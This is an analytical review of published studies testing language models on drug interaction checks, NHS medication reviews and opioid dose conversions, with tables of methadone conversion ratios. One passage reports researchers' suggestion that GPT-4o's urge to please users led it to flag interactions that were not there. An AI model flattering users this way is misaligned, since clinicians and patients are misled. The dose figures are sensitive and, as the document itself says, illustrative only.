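ChatGPT-5 could be useful as a first filter. The surgeons took a median of 225 seconds per case, or about 31 hours for all 500. Reviewing only the 244 flagged cases would take about 15 hours and miss one patient who needed action. This depends on reviewers still reading carefully when four out of five warnings are wrong.

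The calculation also assumes that sensitivity and specificity stay the same in a new clinic, but they may change if the patients there take less common drugs. The simulated patients took well-known medicines for a routine operation, so these figures mostly describe familiar inputs.

### ChatGPT-5 in intensive care

In *Evaluating a large language model (ChatGPT-5) for detecting potential drug–drug interactions*, Ceylan, Ekin and colleagues (2026) used the drug lists of 101 patients in intensive care at a Turkish hospital on one day in September 2025. Each patient was on about eight drugs. They asked ChatGPT-5 to report only D and X interactions and compared its output with UpToDate's interaction checker.

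The abstract reports a sensitivity of 69.8% and a specificity of 52.4%. These figures measure how often ChatGPT-5 gave the same grade as UpToDate, not how often it detected a serious interaction. The researchers left out 17 patients for whom UpToDate found no D or X interaction, and for the remaining 84 they treated D as "positive" and X as "negative". If UpToDate gave a D and ChatGPT-5 an X, the patient counted as an error, although both systems had given a serious warning.

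The labels for sensitivity and positive predictive value also seem to be swapped. UpToDate graded 54 of the 84 patients D, and ChatGPT-5 gave the same grade to 44 of them (81.5%). The paper reports this figure as the positive predictive value and 69.8% as the sensitivity. It also reports a median of zero UpToDate interactions per patient, which can't be right if 84 of the 101 patients had at least one.

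Putting 69.8% and 52.4% into the formulas above would therefore be a mistake. The counts of individual alerts are more useful. ChatGPT-5 produced 726 alerts, all graded D or X, and UpToDate graded the same drug pairs as follows.

| UpToDate's grade | Alerts from ChatGPT-5 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No interaction | 349 | 48% |
| B | 35 | 5% |
| C | 262 | 36% |
| D | 59 | 8% |
| X | 21 | 3% |

UpToDate also rated the interaction serious in 80 of 726 alerts, or 11%. ChatGPT-5 also missed 25 interactions that UpToDate graded D. If these counts are complete, it found 59 of 84 such interactions, about 70%. It warned of at least one serious interaction for each of the 17 patients who had none according to UpToDate.

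Longer drug lists make false alarms more likely. Eight drugs form 28 pairs. If all 28 are harmless and a checker has a 5% chance of wrongly flagging each one, independently of the others, the chance of at least one false warning is 1 − 0.95²⁸, or 76%. A checker with 95% specificity for each pair can therefore give a false alarm to most patients who take eight drugs.

Ceylan and colleagues suggest that ChatGPT-5 warned too often because it wasn't given kidney results, doses or other details about the patient. This probably isn't the main reason, since UpToDate's checker was given the same drug lists. ChatGPT-5 may also have warned too often because its prompt didn't exclude deliberate combinations, such as several blood pressure drugs taken together, which the researchers didn't count as interactions.

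### A test without harmless cases

Results from a study of anaesthesia look much more favourable. In *ChatGPT as a Tool for Perioperative Safety*, Lee, Simon and colleagues (2026) gave the free version of GPT-5 descriptions of 40 patients about to have surgery. OpenEvidence had generated the descriptions, and an anaesthetist had checked them. The researchers asked about each patient twice, from two new accounts, and scored the answers against Lexicomp. An answer counted as correct only if it covered every interaction graded C, D or X and gave suitable advice.

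GPT-5 got 39 of 40 cases right in the first run and 37 of 40 in the second, or 95% overall. In all four wrong answers, it identified at least one major interaction but left something out. For a patient taking fluoxetine and methadone, for example, it didn't mention that fluoxetine affects how the body breaks down methadone. GPT-5 got no case wrong in both runs, so combining the answers from the two runs would have caught all four omissions.

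However, every case contained an interaction, and the prompt asked whether there were any, so the study can't show how often GPT-5 would warn about harmless combinations. Such warnings were its main weakness in the other two studies. The 95% is therefore compatible with the intensive care results, in which most warnings were wrong.

### What web search changes

*Large language models management of medications*, by Henry, Xu and colleagues, did include harmless cases. In summer 2025 they gave 83 lists of three to six drugs, with doses and routes, to GPT-4o and asked it to name the interacting pair or answer "No interaction". They asked about each list five times without web search and five times using a version of the model that could search once. Checked against Lexicomp, an average of 54.7% of answers were correct without search and 69.2% with it.

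The table shows how many lists got a correct answer all five times.

| Lexicomp grade | Lists | Without search | With search |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 30 | 7 | 19 |
| D | 23 | 10 | 20 |
| X | 6 | 1 | 4 |
| No interaction | 24 | 15 | 2 |
| All | 83 | 33 | 45 |

With search, GPT-4o did much better on drug lists that contained an interaction and much worse on lists that didn't. It was wrong all five times on nine of the 24 harmless lists when it used search, and on one when it didn't.

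The overall gain from search depends on how many lists contain an interaction. In this test, 59 of 83 lists (71%) did. If only 10 in 100 did, then at the same rates the chatbot would be consistently correct on about 59 of the 100 lists without search and about 15 with it. Search improves consistent correctness only if more than about 56% of lists contain an interaction. A clinic where most lists contain no interaction could turn search on because of the published average and get far more false warnings.

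Henry and colleagues suggest that a tendency to please users may have led the model to report interactions. Web search may also have contributed. People seldom write pages about drugs that don't interact, so a search on a harmless list may return a warning about a related drug or a minor effect. The study doesn't separate these explanations, and the searching version may have differed from ordinary GPT-4o in other ways.

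GPT-4o was also inconsistent. It gave more than one answer for 33 of the 83 lists without search and for 28 with it. Without search, however, it was wrong every time for 20 of the 30 C-grade lists, so repeating the question wouldn't have helped.

### Newer and specialised systems

Developers had replaced most of these models by late 2026, and there is little evidence on their successors. In a revised version of *Open Foundation Models in Healthcare* (2025), two reviewers rated answers from GPT-5.6 Luna and three other models for 12 patients, with and without retrieved documents. They rated five things, including interaction detection. Only Luna had higher average ratings on all five with retrieval than without it. This suggests that newer models may use documents better, but ratings for 12 patients can't show how many interactions a model misses or how often it raises a false alarm.

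*Do large language models differ in their pharmacology-related response quality* (Isleyen and Aydemir, 2026) tested ChatGPT 5.3, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude 4.6 Sonnet on 36 oral surgery questions. Drug interactions were one of five topics. Nobody seems to have repeated the wisdom tooth or intensive care study on these models.

Specialised systems may do better than general chatbots. Sivakumar, Ajeet Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Drug–Drug Interaction Detection in Surgical Inpatients*, tested Katana AI, a language model built for healthcare, on 39 patients taking 293 medicines. Of the 125 interactions it flagged, 117 (93.6%) were correct according to the British National Formulary. The preprint gives 85.9% for pharmacists and a substantially lower figure for ChatGPT. But Katana AI's figure is only the share of its warnings that were correct, and a system can score highly on this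 measure while missing many interactions, as DeepSeek-Chat did with its nine correct warnings.

*MedGuardBench* (2026) includes a test of 750 drug pairs. Models trained for the task found most of the hazards but also often flagged safe pairs.

### Which inputs are hard

Drugs approved after a model's training are the most obvious difficulty, since the model can't have read about their use in patients. The review *Deep learning and generative AI for medical imaging* reports secondhand, from an earlier scoping review, that language models failed on rare interactions and on guidelines published after training. The review by Ong and colleagues mentions outdated information only as a concern raised in earlier studies. Neither review gives a measurement of the effect.

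The closest experiment is in *ColdDDI* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026). *ColdDDI* used 1,900 approved drugs and 565,731 recorded interactions from the DrugBank database, and withheld every interaction of some drugs from training. This is stricter than withholding individual pairs, because a model that has seen a drug interact with fifty others can often guess the fifty-first. In the hardest test, the model had seen no interactions for either drug in the pair.

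Liang and colleagues then sorted the interactions by whether DrugBank lists something that could connect the two drugs, such as an enzyme that breaks down both. The table shows the share of interactions found by a small language model trained on the task.

| Type of interaction | Shared link listed | No shared link listed |
|---|---|---|
| Changes the amount of a drug in the body | 89% | 40% |
| Changes a drug's effect | 93% | 62% |

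When the researchers hid the shared link, the model's predictions changed substantially, so it was using the link. But two-thirds of the interactions in the dataset have no such link. The model does well on a new drug if the database already includes how the body handles that drug, and much worse otherwise.

These results don't quite answer the question about new approvals. The withheld drugs were already on the market, and the data used to train the model before its special training could have covered them. Liang and colleagues also found that the model did no better on older drugs than on newer ones. None of these studies ran a direct test, which would match each drug approved after a chatbot's training ended with an older drug that has similar interactions, and ask the same questions about both.

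Interactions among three or more drugs are hard to study. Henry and colleagues used lists of up to six drugs, but each list had at most one interacting pair. The intensive care patients took about eight drugs each, which makes 56 possible groups of three, but the researchers scored only pairs. In the anaesthesia study, one patient took warfarin, citalopram and propofol, and in one of two runs GPT-5 didn't mention that propofol can disturb the heart's rhythm. GPT-5 answered correctly in the other run, so the error is only anecdotal evidence.

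To isolate the effect, a test would need cases where each pair of drugs is acceptable but all three together are dangerous, and matched cases where the third drug is harmless. The usual databases list interactions by pair, so experts would have to determine the correct answers.

Topical and unusual formulations can change the advice, as with warfarin and the painkilling gel. In a separate test, Henry and colleagues asked GPT-4o to list every available form and strength of 290 drugs. Its list was fully correct for 138 of them (47.6%). On average, it left out 1.23 real products per drug and invented 1.14. It made 0.79 errors per drug for drugs with fewer than five products, and 6.08 for those with more than ten. A model that can't correctly list a drug's forms seems unlikely to adjust its interaction advice for them, but this is an inference. The interaction lists stated each drug's form and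 route, but the results aren't broken down by either. None of these studies compared the advice for two drugs taken as tablets with the advice for the same two drugs when one was a gel.

For herbal products, both the chatbots and the reference standards used to grade them are weak. *Effectiveness of ChatGPT, Google Gemini, and Microsoft Copilot*, a study of Thai drug questions, found that all three did poorly on dietary and herbal supplements, though it included only four questions about them. *Herbal medicine use disclosure, database-flagged potential herb-drug interactions* checked the products used by 320 patients in Vietnam against four databases. Medscape flagged 51 different herb-drug pairs, Lexicomp 33, Micromedex 24 and Stockley's 12. A chatbot that matched Medscape exactly would appear to raise dozens of false alarms if the evaluator used Stockley's.

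### When the reference standards disagree

The same objection applies to ordinary drugs. Suriyapakorn, Chairat and colleagues (2019), in *Comparison of potential drug-drug interactions with metabolic syndrome medications*, entered 84 drugs for conditions such as diabetes and high blood pressure into Micromedex and Drugs.com. Of the 1,285 pairs flagged by at least one database, only 481 (37%) had the same severity rating in both. If professional databases disagree this much, some of a chatbot's "errors" might only be differences from the database used to check it.

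The 37% agreement rate overstates the disagreement because it excludes pairs that neither database flagged. The 84 drugs form 3,486 pairs, which leaves about 2,200 that neither flagged. Counting those pairs raises agreement to roughly 77%. Some of the remaining disagreement is only about labels. Drugs.com has no "contraindicated" grade, so 22 pairs rated contraindicated in Micromedex and major in Drugs.com counted as differences. The databases also seemed to disagree about metoprolol, a heart drug, because Micromedex listed some warnings under the names of its two salts, while Drugs.com listed them under "metoprolol".

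The two databases still disagree on many serious interactions. Micromedex rated 155 pairs as major or contraindicated, and Drugs.com rated 105 of these as major. If Micromedex is the reference, Drugs.com has a sensitivity of 68% for serious interactions. If Drugs.com is the reference, Micromedex finds 105 of the 130 pairs rated major, or 81%. Neither percentage shows which database protects patients better.

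Gaps in the reference database limit what any accuracy figure can show. Suppose 100 of 1,000 pairs truly interact but the database lists only 68 of them. A perfect checker would raise 100 warnings, and 32 would count as false alarms, while a checker with the same gaps as the database would get a perfect score. Small differences between chatbots therefore mean little when they are measured against one reference. Agreement between studies is also weaker support than it looks, since so many of them relied on Lexicomp or its grades.

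Disagreement between databases doesn't explain the largest errors, though. Micromedex listed no interaction for nine (7%) of the 130 pairs that Drugs.com rated as major, while UpToDate listed none for 349 (48%) of the 726 serious alerts from ChatGPT-5 in intensive care. The two studies cover different drugs, but the gap is too wide for ordinary differences between editors to explain.

In the wisdom tooth study, the surgeons chose the more serious rating when databases gave different ratings for an interaction. This should have helped models that warn often, yet ChatGPT-5 still had about 195 false alarms. The same rule may have made DeepSeek-Chat look worse than it was by counting some disputed cases as needing action. Future studies could score each model against two databases and report the disputed pairs separately, which would show how many of each model's misses are interactions rated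 serious in both.

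## A medication review system tested on NHS patient records

The interaction studies gave chatbots a list of drugs, sometimes with a short description of the patient. In a full medication review, the reviewer works from the patient's whole record and decides which medicines to stop, start or change. *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (Normand, Borsi and colleagues, 2025) tested a language model on this task with the records of real patients in north-west England. The model flagged a problem for every patient who had one, but its output was fully correct for fewer than half of all patients.

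### The records and the test

The researchers had access to the records of 2,125,549 adults. The records contained coded entries for diagnoses, prescriptions, test results and hospital stays, but not the notes doctors type in their own words. For each patient in the test, the researchers put the entries in date order and gave them to gpt-oss-120b, a model OpenAI released in August 2025 for anyone to download. The model had to list the patient's medication problems, cite evidence for each one, and propose a specific action if one was needed.

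The model did this from memory, without looking anything up. UKAuthority's *i.AI develops MedGuard tool for pharmacists* describes an earlier tool that did consult the British National Formulary, developed by i.AI, the government team whose staff led the study. The results below are not a test of that tool.

The researchers deliberately chose a non-random sample of 300 patients, in three groups of 100. Patients in the first group matched one of ten rules for risky prescribing, such as giving a beta-blocker to someone with asthma. Those in the second matched no rule but were similar to the first group in age, sex, number of medicines and contact with their GP. Those in the third also matched no rule, and the system had flagged half of them. The researchers excluded 23 patients with poor data, leaving 277.

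One experienced clinician assessed each problem the system named and the action it proposed, and noted any problems it had missed. The researchers had first looked for an automatic reference standard in the records but did not find one. After human reviews coded as finding a problem, 30.8% of medicines changed within three months, compared with 30.2% after reviews coded as finding none.

### From detecting a problem to resolving it

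The clinician judged that 206 of the 277 patients had a problem that needed action. The table shows how many of them the system got right at each step.

| Step | Patients | Share of the 206 |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged the patient as having a problem | 206 | 100% |
| Also identified every problem correctly | 121 | 59% |
| Also proposed a correct action | 71 | 34% |

Normand and colleagues give the last figure as 58.7%, which is 71 of the 121 patients who reached that step. For the other 50, the proposed action was partly right in 46 cases and wrong in four. Of all patients with a problem, only about 34% got a fully correct answer.

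For 57 of the 85 patients whose problems the system didn't identify correctly, it named both real and mistaken problems. For the other 28, it named only real problems but missed at least one. The published results leave these 85 patients out of the last step, so some of them may still have got good advice about their main problem.

The system correctly cleared 59 of the 71 patients who needed no action. With the 71 other patients for whom it chose the correct action, it was fully correct for 130 of 277 patients, or 46.9%. This figure depends heavily on the share of patients who have a problem, which was 74.4% in the sample but which the paper estimates at 41.5% in the wider population. At the same success rates, the system would be fully correct for about 63% of that population, although it would be no better at resolving problems.

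The system can also score 100% for detection while missing some problems, because a patient counts as detected if it names at least one real problem. One man took methotrexate, an immune-suppressing drug, without the folic acid that protects against its side effects. The system correctly objected to a different drug, verapamil, because he had heart failure, but it didn't mention the missing folic acid.

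In 52 patients, the clinician agreed that a prescribing rule had found a real problem. The system flagged all 52, but in nine of them (17%) it did not identify the problem the rule had found. When it did, it proposed a correct action in 40 of 43 cases. It therefore resolved 77% of these well-known problems, compared with 34% when it had to get the whole record right. Some of the gap arises because scoring one problem is more lenient than scoring all of them.

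A program that only applied the rules would have its own trouble with context. The clinician disagreed with about 30% of the rules' warnings.

### Five types of failure

The researchers found 178 failures in 148 patients and sorted them by cause.

| Type of failure | Count | What usually went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Overconfidence | 51 | The system advised a change without first finding out more |
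| Guideline and patient | 49 | It applied a general guideline that didn't suit the patient |
| Guideline and practice | 30 | It misunderstood how British prescribing or care works |
| Factual error | 25 | It was wrong about a drug or a guideline |
| Unsafe process | 23 | It had the right goal but an unsafe way to reach it |

The methotrexate case in the overconfidence group involved a patient who also took naproxen, a painkiller that can interact with it. The system flagged the interaction and advised withholding the methotrexate. But specialists prescribe it for serious joint disease, and stopping it could cause a relapse. The clinician wanted a discussion with the patient's rheumatologist first.

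An 80-year-old woman with heart failure, kidney disease and severe frailty had stopped aspirin, a statin and two heart drugs nine months earlier. The system treated these as omissions and recommended restarting all four. Restarting them might suit a fitter patient, but the clinician saw stopping them as sensible end-of-life planning.

The system's misunderstandings of clinical practice often involved flagging deliberate duplicates as errors. A 56-year-old woman took ramipril, a blood pressure drug, as one 2.5 mg and one 1.25 mg tablet. The system flagged the smaller tablet as a duplicate and recommended stopping it. Her intended dose was 3.75 mg, which no single tablet provides, so following the advice would have cut her dose by a third.

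The system sometimes made facts up. Monomil XL is a brand of isosorbide mononitrate, a drug for angina. In reviews of three patients, the system described it once as containing the blood thinner clopidogrel, once as a calcium channel blocker and once as an opioid. Each description could look plausible in its own review, and only someone who knew the brand or looked it up would see the mistake.

The system also made factual errors about painkilling gels. It recommended that an 82-year-old woman with kidney disease stop using a gel immediately because it could injure her kidneys, although far less of the drug reaches the blood from a gel than from a tablet. It also advised against a gel for a patient with a peptic ulcer. The studies in the previous section did not establish whether chatbots adjust their advice for a drug's form, but in these cases, which involved real patients, the model failed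 to do so.

In one case, the system recommended an unsafe process for a 27-year-old woman with severe obesity who was taking a contraceptive pill. It advised stopping the pill before discussing alternatives, which would leave her without contraception in the meantime.

Most of the failures were unlikely to cause serious harm. An experienced clinician rated the likely effect of following the system's advice without checking it, and expected no harm in 48.3% of cases, mild harm in 43.5% and moderate harm in 7.5%. One case was potentially severe and none was likely to be fatal. The percentages correspond to 71, 64 and 11 out of 147, so they seem to count patients rather than the 178 separate failures.

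The potentially severe case was a 76-year-old woman with heart failure and an irregular heartbeat. The system advised her to stop verapamil immediately. Verapamil can worsen heart failure, but she was probably taking it to control her heart rate. Normand and colleagues caution that the mild ratings may reflect the task, since a routine review of long-term medicines offers fewer chances for serious harm than emergency prescribing.

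### Complex patients, repeated runs and other models

The researchers combined the clinician's marks into a score from 0 to 1. The score averaged 0.83 for patients on up to four medicines and 0.65 for those on 15 or more. It also fell with age and with the number of long-term conditions. The three factors usually occur together, and the study couldn't show that any one of them mattered by itself.

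However, complexity poorly predicts which answers are wrong. Age, medicines and conditions together explained only 10% of the variation in scores. If a clinic sent patients with long drug lists to a pharmacist and let the system handle the rest, it would still get many wrong answers.

The researchers also ran the system ten times on each patient's record. Another language model scored each review against a list of problems and actions drawn from the clinician's marks. On average, a patient's best and worst scores differed by 0.55 on a scale from 0 to 1. The scoring model was much more consistent than the system, so most of this variation came from differences between the reviews.

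The decision to flag a patient was more consistent. When rerun, the system flagged 96.4% of the patients it had flagged the first time, but cleared only 62.9% of those it had cleared. By the paper's calculation, a new run would miss about seven of the 206 patients with a problem and clear about 45 of the 71 without one. In the run the clinician marked, the system missed none and cleared 59. A hospital that installed the same system therefore shouldn't expect perfect detection every time.

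The comparison of models used the same automatic scoring.

| Model | Average score |
|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b, medium reasoning | 0.459 |
| gpt-oss-120b, high reasoning | 0.435 |
| gpt-oss-120b, low reasoning | 0.426 |
| gpt-oss-20b, medium reasoning | 0.334 |
| MedGemma 27B | 0.239 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.196 |

MedGemma is a version of Google's Gemma with extra medical training. The training helped, but gpt-oss-120b, a much larger general model, scored nearly twice as high. Letting gpt-oss-120b reason beyond the medium setting didn't help, mainly because it then raised more false alarms.

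The medium setting had an advantage in this comparison because it produced the outputs that the clinician had marked. If another model found a real problem that neither the original system nor the clinician had mentioned, the scoring would count it as a mistake. This advantage probably can't explain the large gaps between model families, but the small differences among the three gpt-oss-120b settings may not be meaningful.

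All six were open models that the researchers could run inside the secure NHS environment, where the hardware was too limited for the largest ones. There seems to be no comparable test of a leading 2026 model on full patient records. Size made a large difference here, so 46.9% may not be the limit of what language models can do.

### Is context the main problem?

Normand and colleagues conclude that the main obstacle is applying knowledge in context, because only 25 of the 178 failures were factual errors. If they are right, giving the model a better drug database would not fix most of the failures.

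The ratio depends on how the failures are sorted. The paper attributes the 30 misunderstandings of British practice to "a gap in base knowledge". Counting these as missing knowledge changes the totals to 123 and 55, or about two to one. Other failures could also fit either category. The system recommended that a woman stop amitriptyline immediately, although patients need to reduce it over several weeks. The paper classifies this as an unsafe process, but the model may not have retrieved the fact that the drug needs tapering.

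The duplicate prescriptions are evidence for both explanations. The prompt stated that doctors often prescribe two strengths of a drug to reach the right dose, but the model still flagged the two ramipril tablets as a problem, which looks like a failure to apply that information. In another patient, it recommended replacing a 2 mg and a 4 mg perindopril tablet with one 6 mg tablet. No such tablet exists, and a product list would have corrected the mistake.

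The lack of free text is a more serious objection. Some of the advice was wrong because of things a doctor might have written in the notes, such as the patient's wishes or the reason for a prescription, and the system didn't have those notes. But the clinician worked from the same records, so missing notes can't be the whole explanation. For example, the record of a 39-year-old woman with type 1 diabetes showed no insulin, and the system recommended starting it urgently. The clinician realised that she must already be getting insulin, probably from a hospital clinic, since people with type 1 diabetes can't live without it.

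The model also seems to have received some explanatory text. A 95-year-old man had prescriptions for both ramipril and quinapril, two drugs of the same type. According to the case description, there was a note that he was getting ramipril only until quinapril was back in stock. The system still warned that he was taking both.

When information was missing, the clinician's answer was often to find out more before changing anything, but the prompt discouraged this. It required specific actions that would directly resolve the problem. A referral to a specialist counted only if the model also stated what needed to happen, and monitoring didn't count if a medicine was the cause. The prompt gave "Stop verapamil immediately" as an example of a good answer for a patient also taking a beta-blocker, which is almost exactly the advice in the one potentially severe failure.

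The researchers wrote the prompt this way to avoid many vague suggestions to see a doctor, and they acknowledge that the wording may have contributed to the overconfidence. Different instructions may therefore prevent some of those 51 failures. The system also had only one attempt at each record and couldn't ask questions.

The marking procedure may also have affected the ratio. The clinician first reviewed the record without the system's output, but had the output on screen when marking problems and actions, which can make a reviewer more likely to agree with it. If seeing the output had no effect, a new run should match the clinician's yes-or-no verdicts about as often as the original run did. The original matched 95.7% of them, while a new run would match an estimated 87.8%. Normand and colleagues treat the difference of 7.9 percentage points as the minimum effect of seeing the output.

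A clinician influenced in this way might still notice that a plan is wrong for a frail patient, but accept a plausible threshold or drug description without checking it. The study would then undercount factual errors in particular. *Conducting medication reviews*, a comparison of ChatGPT with health professionals, avoided this problem by using 51 reviews that a geriatric specialist and a hospital pharmacist had already completed. Two other pharmacists then scored how well ChatGPT's reviews agreed with the completed ones.

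With only one clinician, there was also nobody to correct a mistaken mark. The system recommended a statin for a woman with ischaemic heart disease, and the study lists this as a factual error because her estimated ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease was 7.8%, below the 10% threshold. But that risk score is meant for people who don't yet have cardiovascular disease, and she already had it, so the system's advice may well have been right.

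Even on the less favourable count, most failures involve more than a missing fact, so the argument against relying on a better database alone still stands. The claim that the same types of failure appear in other models is weaker, because the comparison of models reports only overall scores, and a stronger model could have a quite different mix of errors.

### Adding a lookup

*Locally Deployed Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Outpatient Prescription Review* (Liu, Ding and colleagues, 2026), a study at a Chinese teaching hospital, shows that looking up drug information can fix some errors. The study used Qwen3-14B, an open model much smaller than gpt-oss-120b. For each drug on a prescription, the software used the drug's code to find its official package insert and added the text on uses, doses, warnings and interactions to the prompt. It was designed to refer any drug without an entry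 to a pharmacist.

On the same 213 prescriptions, the model made false statements about 42 without the inserts and 10 with them. Eight of the remaining 10 errors concerned drug interactions, mostly in prescriptions with more than two drugs. With the inserts, the model flagged all 62 prescriptions that senior pharmacists had judged inappropriate, and wrongly flagged 15 of the other 151. The pharmacists set this reference standard without seeing the model's output.

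If a lookup removed the same share of the NHS system's factual errors, it would eliminate about 19 of the 25, leaving 159 of the 178 failures. It might also prevent some of the mistakes about tablet strengths. But Qwen3-14B made false statements about a fifth of the prescriptions when working from memory, so a lookup may matter more for a small model than the NHS figures suggest.

The task was also much easier than the NHS one. Half of the prescriptions had no more than two drugs, and the model wasn't given the patient's medical history, allergies or kidney function. Most of the inappropriate prescriptions had a drug that didn't match the diagnosis, which can be found by checking the insert. None contained a clinically significant drug interaction. Every drug had an entry, so the study couldn't test what happens when the lookup finds nothing.

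*A Hybrid Knowledge-Grounded Framework for Safety and Traceability in Prescription Verification* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that tries to deal with missing patient information. A language model divides the review into separate checks, such as dose or allergy. Fixed rules then turn each check into a database query, so the model can't invent the query. The final report lists the problems found and the "information gaps", meaning patient data that the system needed but didn't have. For the woman taking verapamil, such a system could have listed her reason for taking it as an information gap before advising anyone to stop it.

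Zhu and colleagues tested the system on real hospital prescriptions that clinical experts had reviewed. Its F1 score, which combines the share of warnings that are right with the share of problems found, was 13.4% higher than that of a conventional rule-based checker. It also found more of the problems than human experts did.

The system first looks for a dosing rule that fits the patient exactly, for instance by age and kidney function. If there isn't one, it tries a broader rule, such as one for any kidney impairment, and finally uses the standard adult dose. This lets the check run when the database is incomplete, but the system may apply a rule written for ordinary patients to an unusual one.

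## Doses and substitutions that are right only in some conditions

A standard adult dose suits most adults, so a system that defaults to it will usually be right. When the system is wrong, anyone who looks up the rule it used will still find that rule in print. In opioid conversion, for example, a single published table can contain both the ordinary rule and the exception.

### Switching a patient to methadone

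Patients who take an opioid for pain sometimes need a different one, for instance because their insurer has changed the drugs it covers, as NEJM's *Rotating opioids* (2023) notes. The prescriber needs a dose of the new drug that relieves pain about as well as the old one, and usually starts from a table of equivalent doses. MSD Manuals' *Equianalgesic Doses of Opioid Analgesics* lists 20 mg of oxycodone by mouth as equivalent to 7.5 mg of hydromorphone. For a patient on 80 mg of oxycodone a day, this gives 30 mg of hydromorphone. The prescriber then halves that to 15 mg, because tolerance to one opioid carries over only partly to another (incomplete cross-tolerance).

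When converting oxycodone to hydromorphone, doubling the oxycodone dose doubles the calculated hydromorphone dose. *Beyond the Ladder*, a 2026 toolkit for treating acute pain, describes such conversions as approximate and recommends reducing the calculated dose, usually by 25–50%, depending on the patient's pain and risk.

Methadone is an exception to the fixed-ratio rule. The MSD table lists 30 mg of oral morphine as equivalent to 20 mg of oral methadone, a ratio of 1.5 to 1, but that ratio comes from single-dose studies. For daily use, a footnote gives ratios that some experts suggest, rising from 2 to 1 for patients on less than 30 mg of morphine a day to 20 to 1 for those on 1,000 mg or more.

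Here is what the two methods give for the same patients. The figures illustrate the size of an error and are not dosing advice.

| Oral morphine per day | Methadone at a fixed 1.5 to 1 | Ratio for that daily dose | Methadone at that ratio | Fixed result is higher by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 mg | 40 mg | 4 to 1 | 15 mg | 2.7 times |
| 200 mg | 133 mg | 8 to 1 | 25 mg | 5.3 times |
| 400 mg | 267 mg | 12 to 1 | 33 mg | 8 times |
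| 600 mg | 400 mg | 15 to 1 | 40 mg | 10 times |
| 1,200 mg | 800 mg | 20 to 1 | 60 mg | 13.3 times |

If *D* is the daily morphine dose and *r* is the ratio for that dose, the fixed rule gives *D*/1.5 and the dose-dependent rule gives *D*/*r*. The fixed rule's result is therefore too high by a factor of *r*/1.5, which grows with *r*. Testing only low doses would make the fixed rule look much safer than it is.

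Even the lower methadone figures are too high for a starting dose. MSD Manuals advises cutting the calculated methadone dose by 75–90%, even when the prescriber has used the dose-dependent ratio. For the patient on 200 mg of morphine, that reduces the dose from 25 mg to 2.5–6.25 mg. A system that treated methadone like hydromorphone would halve 133 mg to get 67 mg, which is 11 to 27 times as much. An opioid overdose can stop a patient's breathing, and *Opioid Agonists*, an Elsevier drug reference, notes that patients have died during conversion to methadone.

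The ratio changes partly because methadone is about as potent as morphine in a single dose but becomes more potent with repeated doses, according to DrugCentral, a database that includes the American methadone label. Methadone also stays in the body for a long time, so a prescriber can raise the dose before earlier doses have had their full effect. Incomplete cross-tolerance probably adds to the problem, because much of the tolerance a patient builds up on a very large morphine dose doesn't carry over to methadone. Specialists typically handle these switches, according to NEJM.

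### Thirteen language models on opioid conversion

Marton, Corpman and colleagues (2026) tested thirteen commercial language models on converting a dose of one opioid into an equivalent dose of another. Their paper, *Prompt-engineering improves clinical safety of large language models for opioid equipotency conversion*, is a preprint that hasn't been peer reviewed.

The researchers ran two kinds of test. In one, they made up patients who needed to switch opioids and described each case in four vignettes, worded differently but with the same clinical facts. In the other, they asked for conversions between pairs of opioids at random doses, from 5 to 120 mg a day in morphine equivalents. They sent each question separately so earlier answers couldn't influence later ones.

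An answer counted as tightly accurate if it was 0.85 to 1.15 times the expected dose, and as broadly accurate if it was 0.6 to 1.7 times. The broad range is generous, because a dose 1.7 times the full equivalent is still nearly 1.3 times the full equivalent if the prescriber then cuts it by only 25%, although halving it would bring it down to 0.85 times.

Without help, the models generally had low tight accuracy. The abstract doesn't give the percentages needed to state an error rate for any particular model. According to the abstract, each model kept using a similar wrong ratio for a given pair of opioids, but the ratios differed widely between models and between pairs.

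If a model converts oxycodone to hydromorphone at 2 to 1 instead of the 2.67 to 1 in the MSD table, its answer will be a third too high at every dose. This error fails the tight standard but passes the broad one, and asking the model again would produce the same error.

Wording accounted for 76% of the variance in responses to the same scenario, but that share doesn't show how much the answers changed. If a model's answers had a standard deviation of 10 mg, the variance would be 100, and removing the 76 due to wording would leave a standard deviation of about 5 mg. If the standard deviation were only 1 mg, the effect of wording would hardly matter to the patient.

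The clinical facts were the same in all four vignettes, so a reliable system should have given nearly the same dose for each. A hospital could badly underestimate the variation in doses by testing one wording many times.

Adding reference tables and explanations of units to the prompt improved accuracy significantly. More than half of the thirteen models then got a high proportion of their morphine-equivalent conversions within the tight range, but as many as six did not.

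The study is less informative about the methadone problem because the abstract doesn't mention whether methadone was among the drugs, and the doses stopped at 120 mg. If the doses were spread evenly over the range, only about one in six would have been above 100 mg, where the MSD ratio rises to 8 to 1. None would have been high enough for the ratios of 12 to 1 and above, where using a fixed ratio does the most harm. Researchers could test the exception directly by giving each model the same methadone conversion at 60, 200, 400 and 1,200 mg of morphine and checking whether its ratio changes.

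### A heart drug and a miscarriage question

Doctors also ask about doses on OpenEvidence, the platform that was cautious in the triage test. The company says almost two-thirds of American physicians actively use it.

UW–Madison School of Pharmacy's *UW Researchers Flag Errors in Popular AI Clinical Tool* (2026) describes a study by Jessica Bergsbaken and colleagues of the advice on medicines given by OpenEvidence, an AI clinical tool. OpenEvidence made mistakes in its dosing recommendations for a heart medication, including a dangerously high dose. When asked about managing a miscarriage, it summarised research that did not apply.

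The published accounts highlight these two examples, far too few to estimate an error rate. WHSLA's *Article of Interest* (2026), a note by a group of medical librarians, describes the study as a literature review combined with specific drug queries. This design can show that an error is possible, but researchers would need a large sample of the questions doctors actually ask to estimate how often it happens.

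The miscarriage answer is still informative. Retrieval is supposed to prevent invented research, and the research here was real, but the platform applied it to the wrong question. A doctor who clicked on the citation would find a genuine paper and would have to read enough of it to notice that it studied something else. According to the librarians' note, other research on OpenEvidence has largely overlooked this kind of mistake.

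The cause of the heart drug error is harder to infer, because the excessive dose alone doesn't show how it arose. The system may have invented a number, misread one, or copied a dose that is correct for another illness or route of administration. Only the last would be a rule used outside its conditions, while the first two would be ordinary factual errors.

Doximity, which makes AI tools for clinicians, published a broader comparison of doses in October 2026. *Popular AI models get medication doses wrong, some dangerously* (Hughes, 2026) reports the company's finding that general-use AI models made many errors and that Doximity's own new dose verification tool did better. Doximity has an obvious commercial interest in that result, because it is trying to stand out as large AI companies move into healthcare.

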